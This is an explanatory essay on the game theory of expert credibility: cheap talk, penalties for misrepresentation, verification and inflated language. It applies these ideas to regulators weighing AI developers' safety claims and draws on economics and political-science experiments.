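# When Penalties for Misrepresentation Make Expert Claims Credible: Theory, AI Developers' Safety Assurances and AI Self-Reports

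## When a listener can trust an expert who knows more

People often have to act on the word of someone who knows more than they do. A patient relies on a surgeon, a juror on a forensic witness, a regulator on the company it regulates. Economists and political scientists model such cases as a game between an expert, who has information that bears on a decision, and a principal, who must make the decision and cannot fully check what the expert says. The expert usually cares which way the decision goes, and may gain by misleading the principal. Researchers study when a principal who understands this should still believe the expert, and one of their main answers is a penalty for misrepresentation. Anyone who must decide how far to rely on AI developers' statements about the safety of their models, or on AI systems' reports about themselves, now faces the same question.

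Suppose a developer knows whether its AI model is safe, but a regulator does not. The developer says the model is safe, and the regulator decides whether to permit its use. Both benefit if the regulator permits a safe model. If the regulator permits an unsafe one, the developer still earns revenue, while most of the harm falls on other people. The same logic applies to a customer or an investor in place of the regulator.

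### Why the bare statement tells the regulator nothing

Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe, which is too low for a permit. A developer wants the permit whether or not its model is safe, so it says "safe" in either case. Hearing "safe" therefore doesn't change the 70 per cent estimate, and the regulator refuses the permit. Even a developer with a safe model is refused, because it has no way to distinguish its true statement from a false one.

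In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (2023), the political scientist Andrew Little proves a general version of this. Little starts with an expert who cares only about what the principal does and always wants a more favourable decision. If some message produced a more favourable decision, every such expert would send it, whatever the facts. A message that every expert sends doesn't change the principal's belief, so no message persuades.

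Economists call such statements cheap talk because they take no money or effort to make, nobody can verify them, and they carry no penalty if false. When experts with different information all say the same thing, the outcome is called pooling, and the principal learns nothing from the statement. When experts with different information say different things, the outcome is called separating, and the principal can infer the facts from the statement. Outcomes can also fall between the two. Suppose 70 of 100 developers have safe models and say so, while 15 of the other 30 falsely claim safety and 15 admit their models are unsafe. A regulator who hears "safe" can put the chance that the model is safe at 70 in 85, or about 82 per cent. After an admission, the chance is zero. Averaged over all 100 developers, the chance is still 70 per cent, as it was before they spoke. Little proves that the average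 always stays the same when the principal is rational. If one message raises the principal's belief, another must lower it, so an expert cannot make the principal more optimistic on average.

Even when an expert and a principal have identical interests, the expert's messages may not inform the principal. The economist Joel Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that cheap talk always permits a "babbling" outcome. In this outcome the principal ignores every message, so the expert has no reason to choose messages with care, and the principal therefore has no reason to start listening.

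### Three ways for words to carry information

Little classifies the solutions to this problem by which assumption they drop. The simplest solution is shared interests. In his model, the expert wants the favourable decision regardless of the facts, but also wants the decision that is right for the principal. With two possible states of the world, honest communication is possible as long as the first motive carries no more than half the weight in the expert's payoff. A developer that would suffer when its model causes harm has some of the second motive, and how much depends on how much of the harm it bears.

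Talk can also become informative when the favourable message costs more for an expert with bad news than for one with good news. If winning the principal over is worth 1 to the expert, an honest outcome exists when the message costs an expert with good news at most 1 and an expert with bad news at least 1. A developer might offer a large public bounty to anyone who can get its model to do something dangerous, which would cost the developer little if the model is safe and a ruinous amount if it isn't. A penalty for lying is the clearest case, since only the false statement is costly. Little notes that experts can end up worse off on average when they communicate by costly signals than when nobody sends any. A penalty that works is less wasteful than most costly signals because, if the expert makes no mistakes, nobody lies and so nobody is penalised.

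When the principal can check a fact, the expert can withhold it but not fake it, so silence is revealing. In Little's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose experts speak up only when their quality is above one half. The principal will then assume that a silent expert's quality is about one quarter. This underestimates experts between one quarter and one half, so they speak up too. The principal then assumes that the remaining silent experts are worse still, which prompts the next group down to speak, until everyone has disclosed. A developer that withheld the results of an independent audit would come close to admitting that they were bad.

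The argument holds only if the principal knows that the expert has something to disclose. Sobel notes that when this is not common knowledge, partial disclosure can be the only stable outcome. For example, a developer that says it has not run a certain test may be hiding a bad result or telling the truth.

### The Lupia–McCubbins conditions

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins combined these routes in one model in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book on how voters who know little about policy can still choose as they would if they knew more. They returned to credibility in *Democracy's Continuing Dilemma* (2019). Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) sets out the 1998 model with its proofs. In the model, a speaker tells a listener that one option is "better" or "worse" than another, and is free to lie. The listener is unsure which option is better,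 whether the speaker shares the listener's interests, and whether the speaker knows the answer.

If nothing else affects the speaker's credibility, the speaker can persuade the listener only if the listener thinks they probably have common interests and that the speaker might know which option is better. The reason for the first condition is easy to see when both options are equally likely to be better and the speaker certainly knows which one is. A speaker with common interests tells the truth and one with opposed interests lies, so the chance that the statement is true equals the chance that interests are common. If that chance is below one half, believing the speaker is worse than tossing a coin.

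Lupia and McCubbins then add three of what they call external forces, which can substitute for common interests: a penalty for lying, a threat of verification, and a cost of speaking that the listener can observe. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) notes that in a courtroom, perjury law provides the penalty and cross-examination provides the verification.

A check on the speaker can substitute for common interests. If the odds are still even and the speaker is still knowledgeable, but the chance of common interests is only 30 per cent, the statement alone is useless. If a check then replaces the speaker's statement with the true answer half the time, the listener hears the truth in that half and in 30 per cent of the rest, or 65 per cent of the time altogether. The message is now worth believing, although nobody's motives have changed. A large enough penalty changes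 the motives, so that even a speaker with opposed interests tells the truth and the listener no longer needs to know whether their interests align. These forces also combine with any interests the parties share, so a developer's word is credible when the penalty it expects, plus the share of the harm it would bear itself, at least equals its gain from lying.

A cost of speaking is the weakest of the three if it is the same for everyone. Speakers who bear it show that they care about the outcome, but an unsafe developer may care as much as a safe one, in which case both will bear it. The cost is evidence of honesty only if it is higher for dishonest speakers.

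Lupia and McCubbins tested this in the laboratory. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, and received advice from another subject whose interests and knowledge depended on hidden die rolls. Lupia reports that people chose competently in a range of such settings. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, replaced the coin tosses with maths problems and had an "endorser" who knew the answer recommend one. The recommendation reliably helped both strong and weak students when the endorser's incentives were clear, because the endorser shared their interests, faced a $15 penalty for lying or was certain to have the recommendation verified. It helped less consistently when the incentives were less clear.

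Boudreau and McCubbins used two competing experts rather than one endorser. With competition alone, weaker students still did worse than stronger ones. Penalties or a threat of verification closed the gap, and within the range tested, small penalties could do this as well as large ones, which is somewhat at odds with the single-endorser results. Findings also differ on the effect of competition alone. In Boudreau's dissertation, it did not enable listeners to improve their decisions, whereas Boudreau and McCubbins, in *Nothing But the Truth?*, found that competing experts told the truth often enough to help, and more often than game theory predicts. In all of these studies, penalties and verification made expert statements more useful. The results are less consistent on how strong the penalties need to be, and since listeners in the courtroom study won or lost only 50 cents a problem, the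 amounts should not be applied to a company with billions at stake.

### What incentives cannot supply

The experimenters showed the experts the correct answer and told everyone that they had done so. Outside the laboratory, listeners can't take for granted that an expert knows the correct answer. A penalty gives a developer a reason to report what it believes, but that belief may be wrong. Suppose a developer faces a ruinous fine for false safety claims and has carefully tested its model for every danger it could think of. It sincerely reports that the model is safe, but the model has a dangerous capability that the developer didn't test for. The regulator, reassured by the fine, issues the permit, and the result is the same disaster that could have followed from a lie.

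A statement is also less reliable when the speaker may not know the answer. With even odds again and an 80 per cent chance of common interests, the statement "better" is true 80 per cent of the time if the speaker certainly knows the answer. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the speaker knows, and ignorant speakers always say "better" because they want that option chosen, the figure drops to 60 per cent.

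The listener must also judge the expert's incentives correctly. In the Lupia–McCubbins model, persuasion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker's interests and knowledge, and on the forces acting on the speaker. Whether the listener then chooses well depends on whether those beliefs are right. Suppose a regulator trusts a developer because the law threatens a heavy fine, but doesn't know that an insurer has agreed to pay it. The developer lies, and the regulator believes the lie because of the fine. A regulator that underrates a real penalty makes the opposite mistake, disregarding an honest developer and keeping a safe model off the market.

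In a survey experiment that Lupia describes, interviewers told most of 1,464 respondents that one of two talk show hosts, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons, and then asked for the respondents' own view. Lupia concludes that a host's influence came fundamentally from perceived knowledge and perceived agreement, which were more basic than ideology. Neither host had to know anything about prisons to have this influence. The motives of real endorsers can be even harder to judge. In Boudreau's example, voters could not tell whether Tom Vilsack, the former governor of Iowa, was informing them or looking after his own career when he endorsed Hillary Clinton after leaving the 2008 presidential race himself.

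### Lies, misleading truths and honest errors

"Misrepresentation" covers several acts, and a penalty for one may not cover another. Sobel defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker thinks is false. A message is deceptive, roughly, if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent.

Lying and deception can each occur without the other. A seller who exaggerates a product's quality lies, but deceives no one if buyers expect the exaggeration and discount for it. A developer deceives without lying if it drops the one safety test it expects the model to fail, runs the others, and announces that the model passed every test it ran. The announcement is true, but a regulator who does not know about the dropped test will think the model is safer than a fuller statement would have suggested. The developer that overlooked a dangerous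 capability said something false but believed it, so on Sobel's definition it did not lie.

A rule against knowing falsehood, like the law of perjury, is aimed at liars. It doesn't penalize the developer that dropped the test or the one that made an honest mistake, and it may not penalize a liar if nobody can prove what the liar believed. Proof is especially hard for claims about probability, which most safety claims are. Sobel gives the example of a weather forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 95 per cent but announces 5 per cent. Sobel would like to call that a lie, but an outsider may have no record of the private estimate and can't establish it from whether it rains.

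The US Federal Trade Commission's test for deceptive practices is broader. As Sobel summarises it, a practice must be misleading from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and must have a material effect on the consumer. Omissions can count, so a claim can be deceptive even if it is literally true, and the developer with the dropped test would risk a penalty.

A regulator could go further and punish every safety claim that turns out false, whatever the developer believed. It would then not have to prove what the developer believed, and developers would have a reason to investigate more carefully before making claims. But careful developers would also risk the penalty, because no amount of testing rules out error completely. Some will qualify their claims until they are uninformative, or make none. The regulator could then no longer treat silence as a sign that a model is unsafe,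 because a developer with a probably safe model would also stay silent if its lawyers were cautious.

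## How large the penalty for a false claim must be

A penalty makes a claim credible if an expert who knows the claim is false would do at least as well by admitting it. How large the penalty must be depends on what the expert would gain by lying, how much of the harm the expert would share, and how often lies are discovered. The example of the developer and the regulator is enough to derive the rule.

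Suppose a developer knows its model is unsafe. If it admits this, the regulator refuses the permit and the developer gains nothing. If it says the model is safe and the regulator believes it, the developer gets a permit worth g. But the permit exposes the regulator, and the public it acts for, to an expected harm L. The developer bears a fraction a of that harm, perhaps because the model could damage its own systems, so its gain shrinks to g − aL. With probability q, someone establishes that the statement was false and the developer pays a penalty F, which costs it qF on average.

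A lie is therefore worth g − aL − qF to the developer. Admitting the truth is worth zero, so the developer has no reason to lie if

qF + aL ≥ g

This is the credibility condition. When it holds, only developers with safe models claim that their models are safe. They make the claim because it gets them the permit and carries no risk, as long as nobody punishes true statements by mistake. The regulator can therefore believe the claim.

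The condition treats a one-in-five chance of losing 500 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. A smaller penalty would be enough for a developer that especially fears large losses.

### Shared harm reduces the penalty needed

Suppose a false claim gains the developer g = 100, causes expected harm of L = 300 and is detected with probability q = 0.2. If the developer bears none of the harm, only the penalty deters the lie, so the expected penalty must be at least 100. Since the penalty falls on only one lie in five, F must be at least 500. A fine of 100, equal to the gain, would leave the liar 80 ahead on average.

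If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it expects to lose 30, so the expected penalty has to cover only the remaining 70 and F can fall to 350. Once the developer bears a third of the harm, it expects to lose 100 and no penalty is needed.

| Developer's share of the harm (a) | Harm it bears (aL) | Gain the penalty must offset | Smallest sufficient penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
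| 0.1 | 30 | 70 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Alignment and penalty are therefore substitutes. In this example, each extra percentage point of the harm that the developer bears reduces the necessary penalty by 15.

A weak penalty is therefore enough only where interests are already close. A penalty of 50 keeps a developer honest if the developer bears 30 per cent of the harm, but a developer that bears only 10 per cent still gains 60 by lying. A regulator that sees a light fine work in one industry can't assume it will work in another, because the fine may have supplied only a tenth of the deterrence, with the firms' own share of the harm supplying the rest.

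Alignment alone can prevent lying only when the gain from lying is no larger than the harm. If the permit were worth 400 rather than 100, a developer that bore the entire harm of 300 would still gain 100 by lying. Deterring the lie would require a penalty of 500.

### When the penalty deters only some developers

We have assumed so far that every unsafe developer has the same gain and bears the same share of the harm, so a given penalty deters all of them or none. Real developers differ in both, and a penalty will usually deter some and not others. The regulator then has to know how much lying it can tolerate.

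Suppose 60 of 100 developers have safe models, and the regulator issues a permit only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that a model is safe. That threshold makes sense if permitting an unsafe model does nine times as much damage as refusing a safe one. All 60 developers with safe models say "safe". If six of the other 40 also say "safe", 60 of the 66 claims are true, or about 91 per cent, and the regulator can issue permits based on them. If seven do, the share of true claims falls just below 90 per cent, and it cannot.

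Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact limit. If s is the share of unsafe developers that lie, the chance that a model is safe, given that its developer says so, is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4s)

For this to be at least 0.9, s can be at most one sixth, so the penalty must deter at least five in six unsafe developers.

The limit depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If 80 of the 100 models were safe, the regulator could rely on the claim as long as no more than four in nine developers of unsafe models lied. If only 30 were safe, the limit would fall to one in 21. When most models are unsafe, the regulator can rely on a claim of safety only if nearly every developer with an unsafe model would find lying unprofitable.

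A penalty designed for the average developer will usually be too small. Suppose the gain from a false claim varies evenly between 40 and 160 across the unsafe developers, with an average of 100 as before, and that none of them bears any of the harm. A penalty of 500 deters only the half that would gain 100 or less. The other 20 lie, so only 60 of 80 claims (75 per cent) are true, which is too low for a permit. To deter five in six, the penalty must be 700, enough to outweigh a gain of 140.

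The regulator cannot solve the problem by ignoring every claim. False claims would then win nothing and still risk the penalty, so unsafe developers would stop making them, and the regulator would again have reason to believe claims. One solution is to grant permits by lottery to only some of the developers who claim safety. If five in seven receive a permit, a false claim is worth five sevenths as much, and a penalty of 500 now deters everyone who would gain up to 140 from a permit. This assumes that a false claim can draw the penalty even if the regulator refuses the permit. Claims are then just reliable enough to act on, but because the penalty is too small, the regulator has to turn away two in seven developers with safe models.

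*Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) finds a similar mixture of truth and lies in a model of lobbying. The lobbyist knows whether voters want a new policy and favours it either way. The politician thinks that voters probably don't want it, and can pay to find out. Lying carries no penalty, but lobbying costs money, which the lobbyist wastes if the politician checks a false claim. If the lobbyist never lied, the politician would not pay to check, and without checks the lobbyist would lie. In the outcome Rasmusen studies, the lobbyist sometimes lies when voters don't want the policy, and the politician sometimes checks.

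Rasmusen's limit on bluffing follows from the same arithmetic as the one-in-six rule, except that the politician acts on any claim that is more likely true than false. If there is an 80 per cent chance that voters oppose the policy, the politician can trust an unchecked claim only if lobbyists with an unpopular policy bluff at most a quarter of the time. In equilibrium, if checking costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, they bluff only one time in 36. If lobbying also costs a fifth of what success is worth to the lobbyist, the politician checks four claims in five and adopts an unwanted policy less than half a per cent of the time.

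Rasmusen also describes an earlier model by Austen-Smith and Wright, in which a lobbyist is penalized if the legislator catches a lie. In that model, lobbying improves the legislator's decisions on average but still leads to occasional mistakes. A penalty can therefore be working even if a regulator discovers an occasional lie, as long as lies are rare enough for the claims to be worth acting on.

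### When the penalty is too large

The credibility condition sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. If 500 is enough, 5,000 also meets the condition and leaves a margin for error. However, the penalty can be too high if honest developers can also incur it.

Suppose that developers who have tested their models carefully and sincerely believe them to be safe are wrong one time in 20, and that when they are wrong, someone establishes it with the usual probability of 0.2. If the law punishes every false claim, an honest developer that says "safe" has a 1 per cent chance of paying the penalty. At F = 500 the expected penalty is 5, which is tolerable for a permit worth 100. At F = 10,000 it is 100, the entire value of the permit, and with any larger F the honest developer does better to stay silent. If developers bear none of the harm themselves, the penalty must therefore lie between 500 and 10,000.

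This range exists only because a liar is 20 times as likely as an honest developer to pay. If the two were equally likely to pay, any penalty large enough to stop the liar would also stop the honest developer, assuming that both value the permit equally. In general, a penalty separates liars from honest speakers only if a liar's expected penalty is at least as large as what the liar would gain, and an honest speaker's is no larger than what the honest speaker would gain.

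As the penalty rises, developers with little to gain are the first to stop making claims. A university laboratory with a safe model might value a permit at only 4. With a penalty of 500, the minimum needed to deter a company with 100 at stake from lying, even an honest claim would cost the laboratory 5 on average. The laboratory therefore makes no claim, and the public loses the use of a safe model.

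Too large a penalty can even make the remaining claims less credible. In the example of 60 developers with safe models and 40 without, suppose that five of the 40 are so close to bankruptcy that no fine deters them from claiming their models are safe. If all 60 developers with safe models also make the claim, 60 of 65 claims are true, or 92 per cent, which is enough for the regulator to act on them. If the regulator then raises the penalty and half of the 60 stay silent because the risk of an honest error is too great, the five still make their false claims. Only 30 of 35 claims are now true, or 86 per cent, and the regulator has to stop relying on them.

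A developer may hedge instead of staying silent. For example, "We found no dangerous capabilities in the tests we ran" remains true even if the model later proves dangerous. An honest developer may prefer this wording because it avoids punishment for a mistake, but a developer that privately suspects the model is dangerous can use it with as little risk. The chance of a penalty is then close to zero for both, so the statement is cheap talk again. The regulator could insist on an unqualified statement that the model is safe, but the honest developer would then have to either risk a penalty for a mistake or stay silent.

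Another remedy is to punish only claims that the developer knew to be false, although this is harder to prove. Suppose this stricter test cuts the liar's chance of paying from 20 to 10 per cent and the honest developer's from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The smallest effective penalty doubles to 1,000, while the largest that an honest developer will tolerate rises to 100,000. The stricter test is an improvement here because it reduces the honest developer's risk by a larger factor than the liar's, provided that the regulator can collect the larger penalty.

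The experimental evidence on over-deterrence is indirect. Boudreau and McCubbins describe an experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez in which subjects could learn from one another, sometimes at a price. When information was free, 97 per cent of subjects chose to receive it. A small charge cut this to 50 per cent and a larger one to 4 per cent. When subjects had to pay to exchange reasons for their answers, they did worse than subjects who couldn't communicate at all. But in Boudreau and McCubbins's own experiment, charging experts $1 each time they gave a reason did not significantly affect their honesty or their listeners' decisions. Both experiments charged for communication whether it was true or false, rather than punishing honest mistakes. They show that such charges can suppress useful communication, but not how large a penalty for error would have to be to do the same.

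### Penalties for lying in the laboratory

The coin-toss experiments of Lupia and McCubbins tested whether listeners respond to a speaker's incentives as the theory predicts. As Lupia describes them, the adviser earned money for the listener's correct guesses in some trials and for wrong guesses in others. In selected trials, the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a chance of verification or a cost of speaking. They recorded whether the listener followed the advice and whether the listener made the same choice they would have made with full information. They measured both because a listener may follow a liar's advice and choose badly. The model predicted that listeners would follow the advice and choose well if the penalty or the chance of verification was large enough.

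Even with perfect incentives, subjects in such experiments rarely behave perfectly. Boudreau and McCubbins report that when Lupia and McCubbins paid subjects to predict heads, whatever the coin showed, the subjects did so only 86 per cent of the time. In Boudreau and McCubbins's own sessions, subjects who behaved oddly said afterwards that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. A result of about 85 per cent may therefore be close to the best achievable in a laboratory.

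Boudreau tested the size of the penalty more directly, with 369 students and maths problems that each had two possible answers. Listeners gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. In the penalty sessions, the endorser who advised them gained 50 cents for each listener who was wrong and lost 50 cents for each who was right. With the usual 11 listeners, the endorser was therefore $11 better off if they were all wrong than if they were all right. Because the endorser shared none of the listeners' interest in being right and every lie drew the penalty (q = 1), the credibility condition required a penalty of at least $11. Boudreau tested penalties of $15, $5 and $1.

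In the verification sessions, Boudreau rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether to check the endorser's statement. If a check revealed a lie, she gave the listeners the correct answer instead and charged the endorser $2. The listeners knew the odds of a check but not whether she had checked a particular statement.

| What the listeners had to go on | Average earnings per problem | Significantly better than no advice? |
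|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13 cents | – |
| Endorser with the same interests | 42 cents | Yes |
| $15 penalty | 39 cents | Yes |
| $5 penalty | 10 cents | No |
| $1 penalty | 17 cents | Yes |
| Certain verification | 39 cents | Yes |
| 90 per cent chance of verification | 25 cents | Yes |
| 70 per cent chance | 16 cents | No |
| 50 per cent chance | 23 cents | Yes |
| 30 per cent chance | 8 cents | No |

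The $15 penalty worked nearly as well as common interests. Penalties below $11 did little or nothing, as the credibility condition suggests. Listeners earned more under the $1 penalty than under the $5 one, and more with a 50 per cent chance of verification than with a 70 per cent chance, which no simple theory would predict. Some of these groups were small (39 students for the $5 penalty and 31 for the 50 per cent chance), so the ordering among the weak conditions may be noise. The gap between the weak and strong conditions is much harder to attribute to noise.

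Another difficulty is that an incentive only just strong enough to make the endorser tell the truth may not help much if listeners have to do the sums to see it. In this experiment, a lie that listeners would believe pays off on average only if the chance of verification is below about 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, the endorser therefore had an incentive to tell the truth, yet listeners earned only 25 cents, far less than when verification was certain. Boudreau classes this condition among those in which the endorser's incentives were unclear.

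Boudreau and McCubbins found a different pattern with 324 students and two competing experts, one of whom gained from right answers and the other from wrong ones. Compared with competition alone, penalties of $15, $5 and $1 raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44, 45 and 41 percentage points respectively. Verification without a penalty had no significant effect on honesty, even when it was certain. A 50 per cent chance of verification, with a $1 penalty for an expert caught lying, raised truth-telling by 41 points. The experts apparently responded much more to the prospect of paying for a lie than to the prospect of the experimenter correcting it.

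One likely reason a $1 penalty achieved so much here and so little with a single endorser is that a rival expert lowers the gain from lying. If the rival tells the truth, a lie leaves listeners with two conflicting statements, and many will fall back on their own calculations. The lie may then sway only a few of them, and a small penalty can outweigh the remaining gain. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the $15 penalty runs from 18 to 70 points, and those for the smaller penalties are about as wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between penalty sizes. On one measure, the accuracy of listeners' answers, the $15 penalty did significantly better than the $5 one.

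Many people also dislike lying, even when they would gain by it. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. Subjects typically observed something in private, such as the roll of a die, and earned more if they reported a higher number. They gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, although nobody could check an individual report and the credibility condition therefore predicts that everyone will claim the maximum. They remained reluctant to lie when the stakes were 500 times as high. For someone who dislikes lying, a penalty only has to outweigh the part of the gain that this dislike doesn't already offset. A small penalty that keeps a student honest may therefore be too small for a company, where the people who profit from a misleading statement may not be the ones who wrote it.

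The use of students matters less for the listeners. Boudreau argues that her results understate how much good advice would help the general public, because her subjects had all taken a university entrance test in mathematics and could solve some of the problems unaided. The more serious limitation is that the experimenters removed most of the uncertainty that a regulator faces. Everyone knew the size of the penalty, and the experimenters quizzed subjects on the rules to make sure they understood them. The experiments are good evidence that people can use a penalty to judge whom to believe when they know exactly what it is, but they show little about what happens when listeners have to guess it.

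In the sessions with a fixed penalty, every lie incurred it. If only one lie in five had incurred the $15 penalty, the expected cost of lying would have been $3, less than the $11 that a successful lie could earn. The penalty would have had to be $55 just to offset that gain.

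## Claims that can be exaggerated by degrees

A developer that can only say "safe" or "unsafe" can tell only one lie, and a large enough penalty deters it. Most expert claims are matters of degree, such as how low a risk is, how many attacks the safeguards stop, or how likely a task is to succeed. Experts can exaggerate these claims by small amounts. Small exaggerations usually draw a small penalty or none, so a threat that deters outright lies may do little to deter them.

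Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The developer knows this number but can report a different one to the regulator, who then decides how widely to permit the model's use, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants the permit to match the model's safety, so a model at 0.30 should get 0.30. The developer wants the permit to be slightly higher, by an amount b that economists call the expert's bias. If b = 0.05, the developer of a model at 0.30 wants a permit of 0.35. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual permit and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

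### Why only coarse categories survive without a penalty

Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved this problem for cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Exact reporting fails even when the bias is tiny. If the regulator believed every number, a developer whose true number was 0.30 would report 0.35. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the developer would report 0.40, and so on without end.

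Rough categories can survive where exact numbers can't, because claiming the next category up moves the regulator too far. With b = 1/20, at most three categories are possible:

- "low" safety, from 0 to 2/15 (about 0.13), which gets a permit of 0.07
- "medium", from 2/15 to 7/15 (about 0.47), which gets 0.30
- "high", from 7/15 to 1, which gets 0.73

Each permit is the midpoint of its category, which is the regulator's best guess. A developer at 0.40 wants a permit of 0.45. The permit for "medium" is 0.15 too small and the permit for "high" is 0.28 too large, so the developer truthfully says "medium", even though nobody would punish a lie.

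The boundaries follow from the same comparison. A developer exactly on a boundary must find the two neighbouring categories equally attractive, so the permit it wants must lie halfway between the two on offer. This requires each category to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. With three categories, the extra widths take up 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the scale, and splitting the remaining 0.4 equally gives the lowest category a width of 2/15. Four categories are impossible because the extra widths alone would total 1.2, more than the whole scale. Once b reaches 1/4, even a second category would have to be at least as wide as the whole scale, so the regulator learns nothing.

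| Bias (b) | Most categories possible | Width of the top category | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. Outcomes with fewer categories are also possible, down to a single category (babbling), but Crawford and Sobel show that under further assumptions, which this example meets, both sides do best on average with the most categories. They also show that the regulator does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such category outcomes exist, though the theorem is correct.

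Cheap talk loses so much information that the regulator might do better to let the developer decide. If a developer with b = 0.05 chose its own permit, every permit would be too large by 0.05, which is less than the typical error of 0.13 when the regulator relies on a three-category report. The economist Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that, in this example, the regulator should hand over the decision whenever cheap talk could be informative at all.

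People in experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5, and a receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. The receiver wanted the action to match the number, while the sender wanted it to be higher than the number by 0, 1 or 2, an amount called the bias. In theory, a sender with a bias of 1 can reveal only whether the number is 1, and a sender with a bias of 2 can reveal nothing. In both cases senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number. Receivers trusted the messages too much and usually chose actions that were too high. As Crawford and Sobel predicted, messages were more informative when the bias was smaller.

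One explanation is that senders dislike lying and dislike large lies more than small ones. Subjects disliked lying in the die-rolling studies that Abeler and colleagues collected. Crawford favours a different explanation, that people start from the literal meaning of a message and think only a step or two beyond it.

### A penalty that grows with the exaggeration

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a cost of lying to Sobel and Crawford's problem. In Kartik's main example, the cost is k times the square of the gap between the report and the truth. Such a cost can come from a fine that rises with the square of the gap, if misstatements are detected with a fixed probability q. Then k is q multiplied by the severity of the fine.

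If the regulator believed every report, with b = 0.05 again and k = 0.5, a developer that overstated its score by 0.01 would gain 0.0009 from the better permit and face an expected penalty of only 0.00005. Halving a small exaggeration roughly halves the gain but quarters the expected penalty, so the developer would always benefit from exaggerating at least slightly, however large k is.

Developers still exaggerate, but only until the added penalty for going further would equal the added benefit. Over most of the scale, their claims exceed the truth by about b/k, here 0.10. The regulator knows this and subtracts that amount from the claim.

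| True safety | Report | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Nearly every report is false, yet the regulator can work out the exact truth from most of them. Kartik calls this inflated language. The developers gain nothing from exaggerating, since the regulator corrects for it, and they still bear the expected fines. But a developer that stopped exaggerating would do worse. If its model were at 0.50 and it reported 0.50, the regulator would assume the model was at 0.40, because developers with models at 0.40 report 0.50.

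In this example, the fines cut the regulator's typical error from 0.13 to about 0.01, even though only the developers with the worst and best possible models tell the literal truth. A regulator that judged the fines by whether they had stopped exaggeration would therefore conclude that they had failed, despite this improvement.

This result depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the misstatement. If every misstatement, however small, instead carried the same expected fine, a fine of b², here 0.0025, would keep every report literally true, because that is the most a developer can gain by exaggerating when the regulator believes its report. This applies the credibility condition for yes-or-no claims to each point on the scale. But such a rule would punish a rounding error as heavily as a fraud, and no developer can measure safety exactly. Rules that tolerate small errors and reserve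 heavy fines for gross ones are more workable, but they produce inflated language.

### Why the top rating is the least informative

The last two rows of the table differ because every developer whose model is above about 0.88 reports a perfect 1.00. The regulator can't tell these developers apart, so it gives them all 0.94. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind remains however severe the penalty is. Each developer must exaggerate to stand out from those just below it, but no report can exceed 1, the true value for the best possible model, so developers slightly below that run out of higher numbers to report.

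With a harsher penalty, fewer models report a perfect score, but some still do. Multiplying k by ten, to 5, reduces the usual exaggeration from 0.10 to 0.01, and only models above about 0.984 then report a perfect score. Multiplying k by ten again raises that threshold to about 0.998.

If the conflict of interest, b, rises to 0.5 while k stays at 0.5, every developer whose model is above about 0.16 reports a perfect score. The penalty is still useful, because without it the regulator would learn nothing at so large a bias. But the regulator can identify only the worst sixth of models, and even a model at 0.16 gets a report of about 0.6. In general, the penalty raises the bias at which communication breaks down completely from 1/4 to k + 1/4. Kartik also finds numerically that when k is at least 1/4, the regulator does better to listen to the developer than to let the developer decide, whatever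 the bias.

Kartik shows that an outcome passes a standard test of what the regulator would believe after an unexpected report only if low scores stay distinguishable and high ones pool. This doesn't rule out every other outcome. When the penalty is weak and the bias small, there can be several groups at the top. They all claim the perfect score and differ only in accompanying words that carry no penalty, just as companies that report similar profits may explain them differently.

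The ratings of Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, show how inflated a scale can become. As Crawford tells it, the bank rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and Blodget gave no internet company a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. Investors could therefore learn very little from a good rating, though a rare bad one would have been informative. Blodget first rated the marketing firm LifeMinders while the bank was seeking its business. He kept it at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while its price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and privately told colleagues that it was worthless. Regulators later fined him millions of dollars and banned him from the industry for life.

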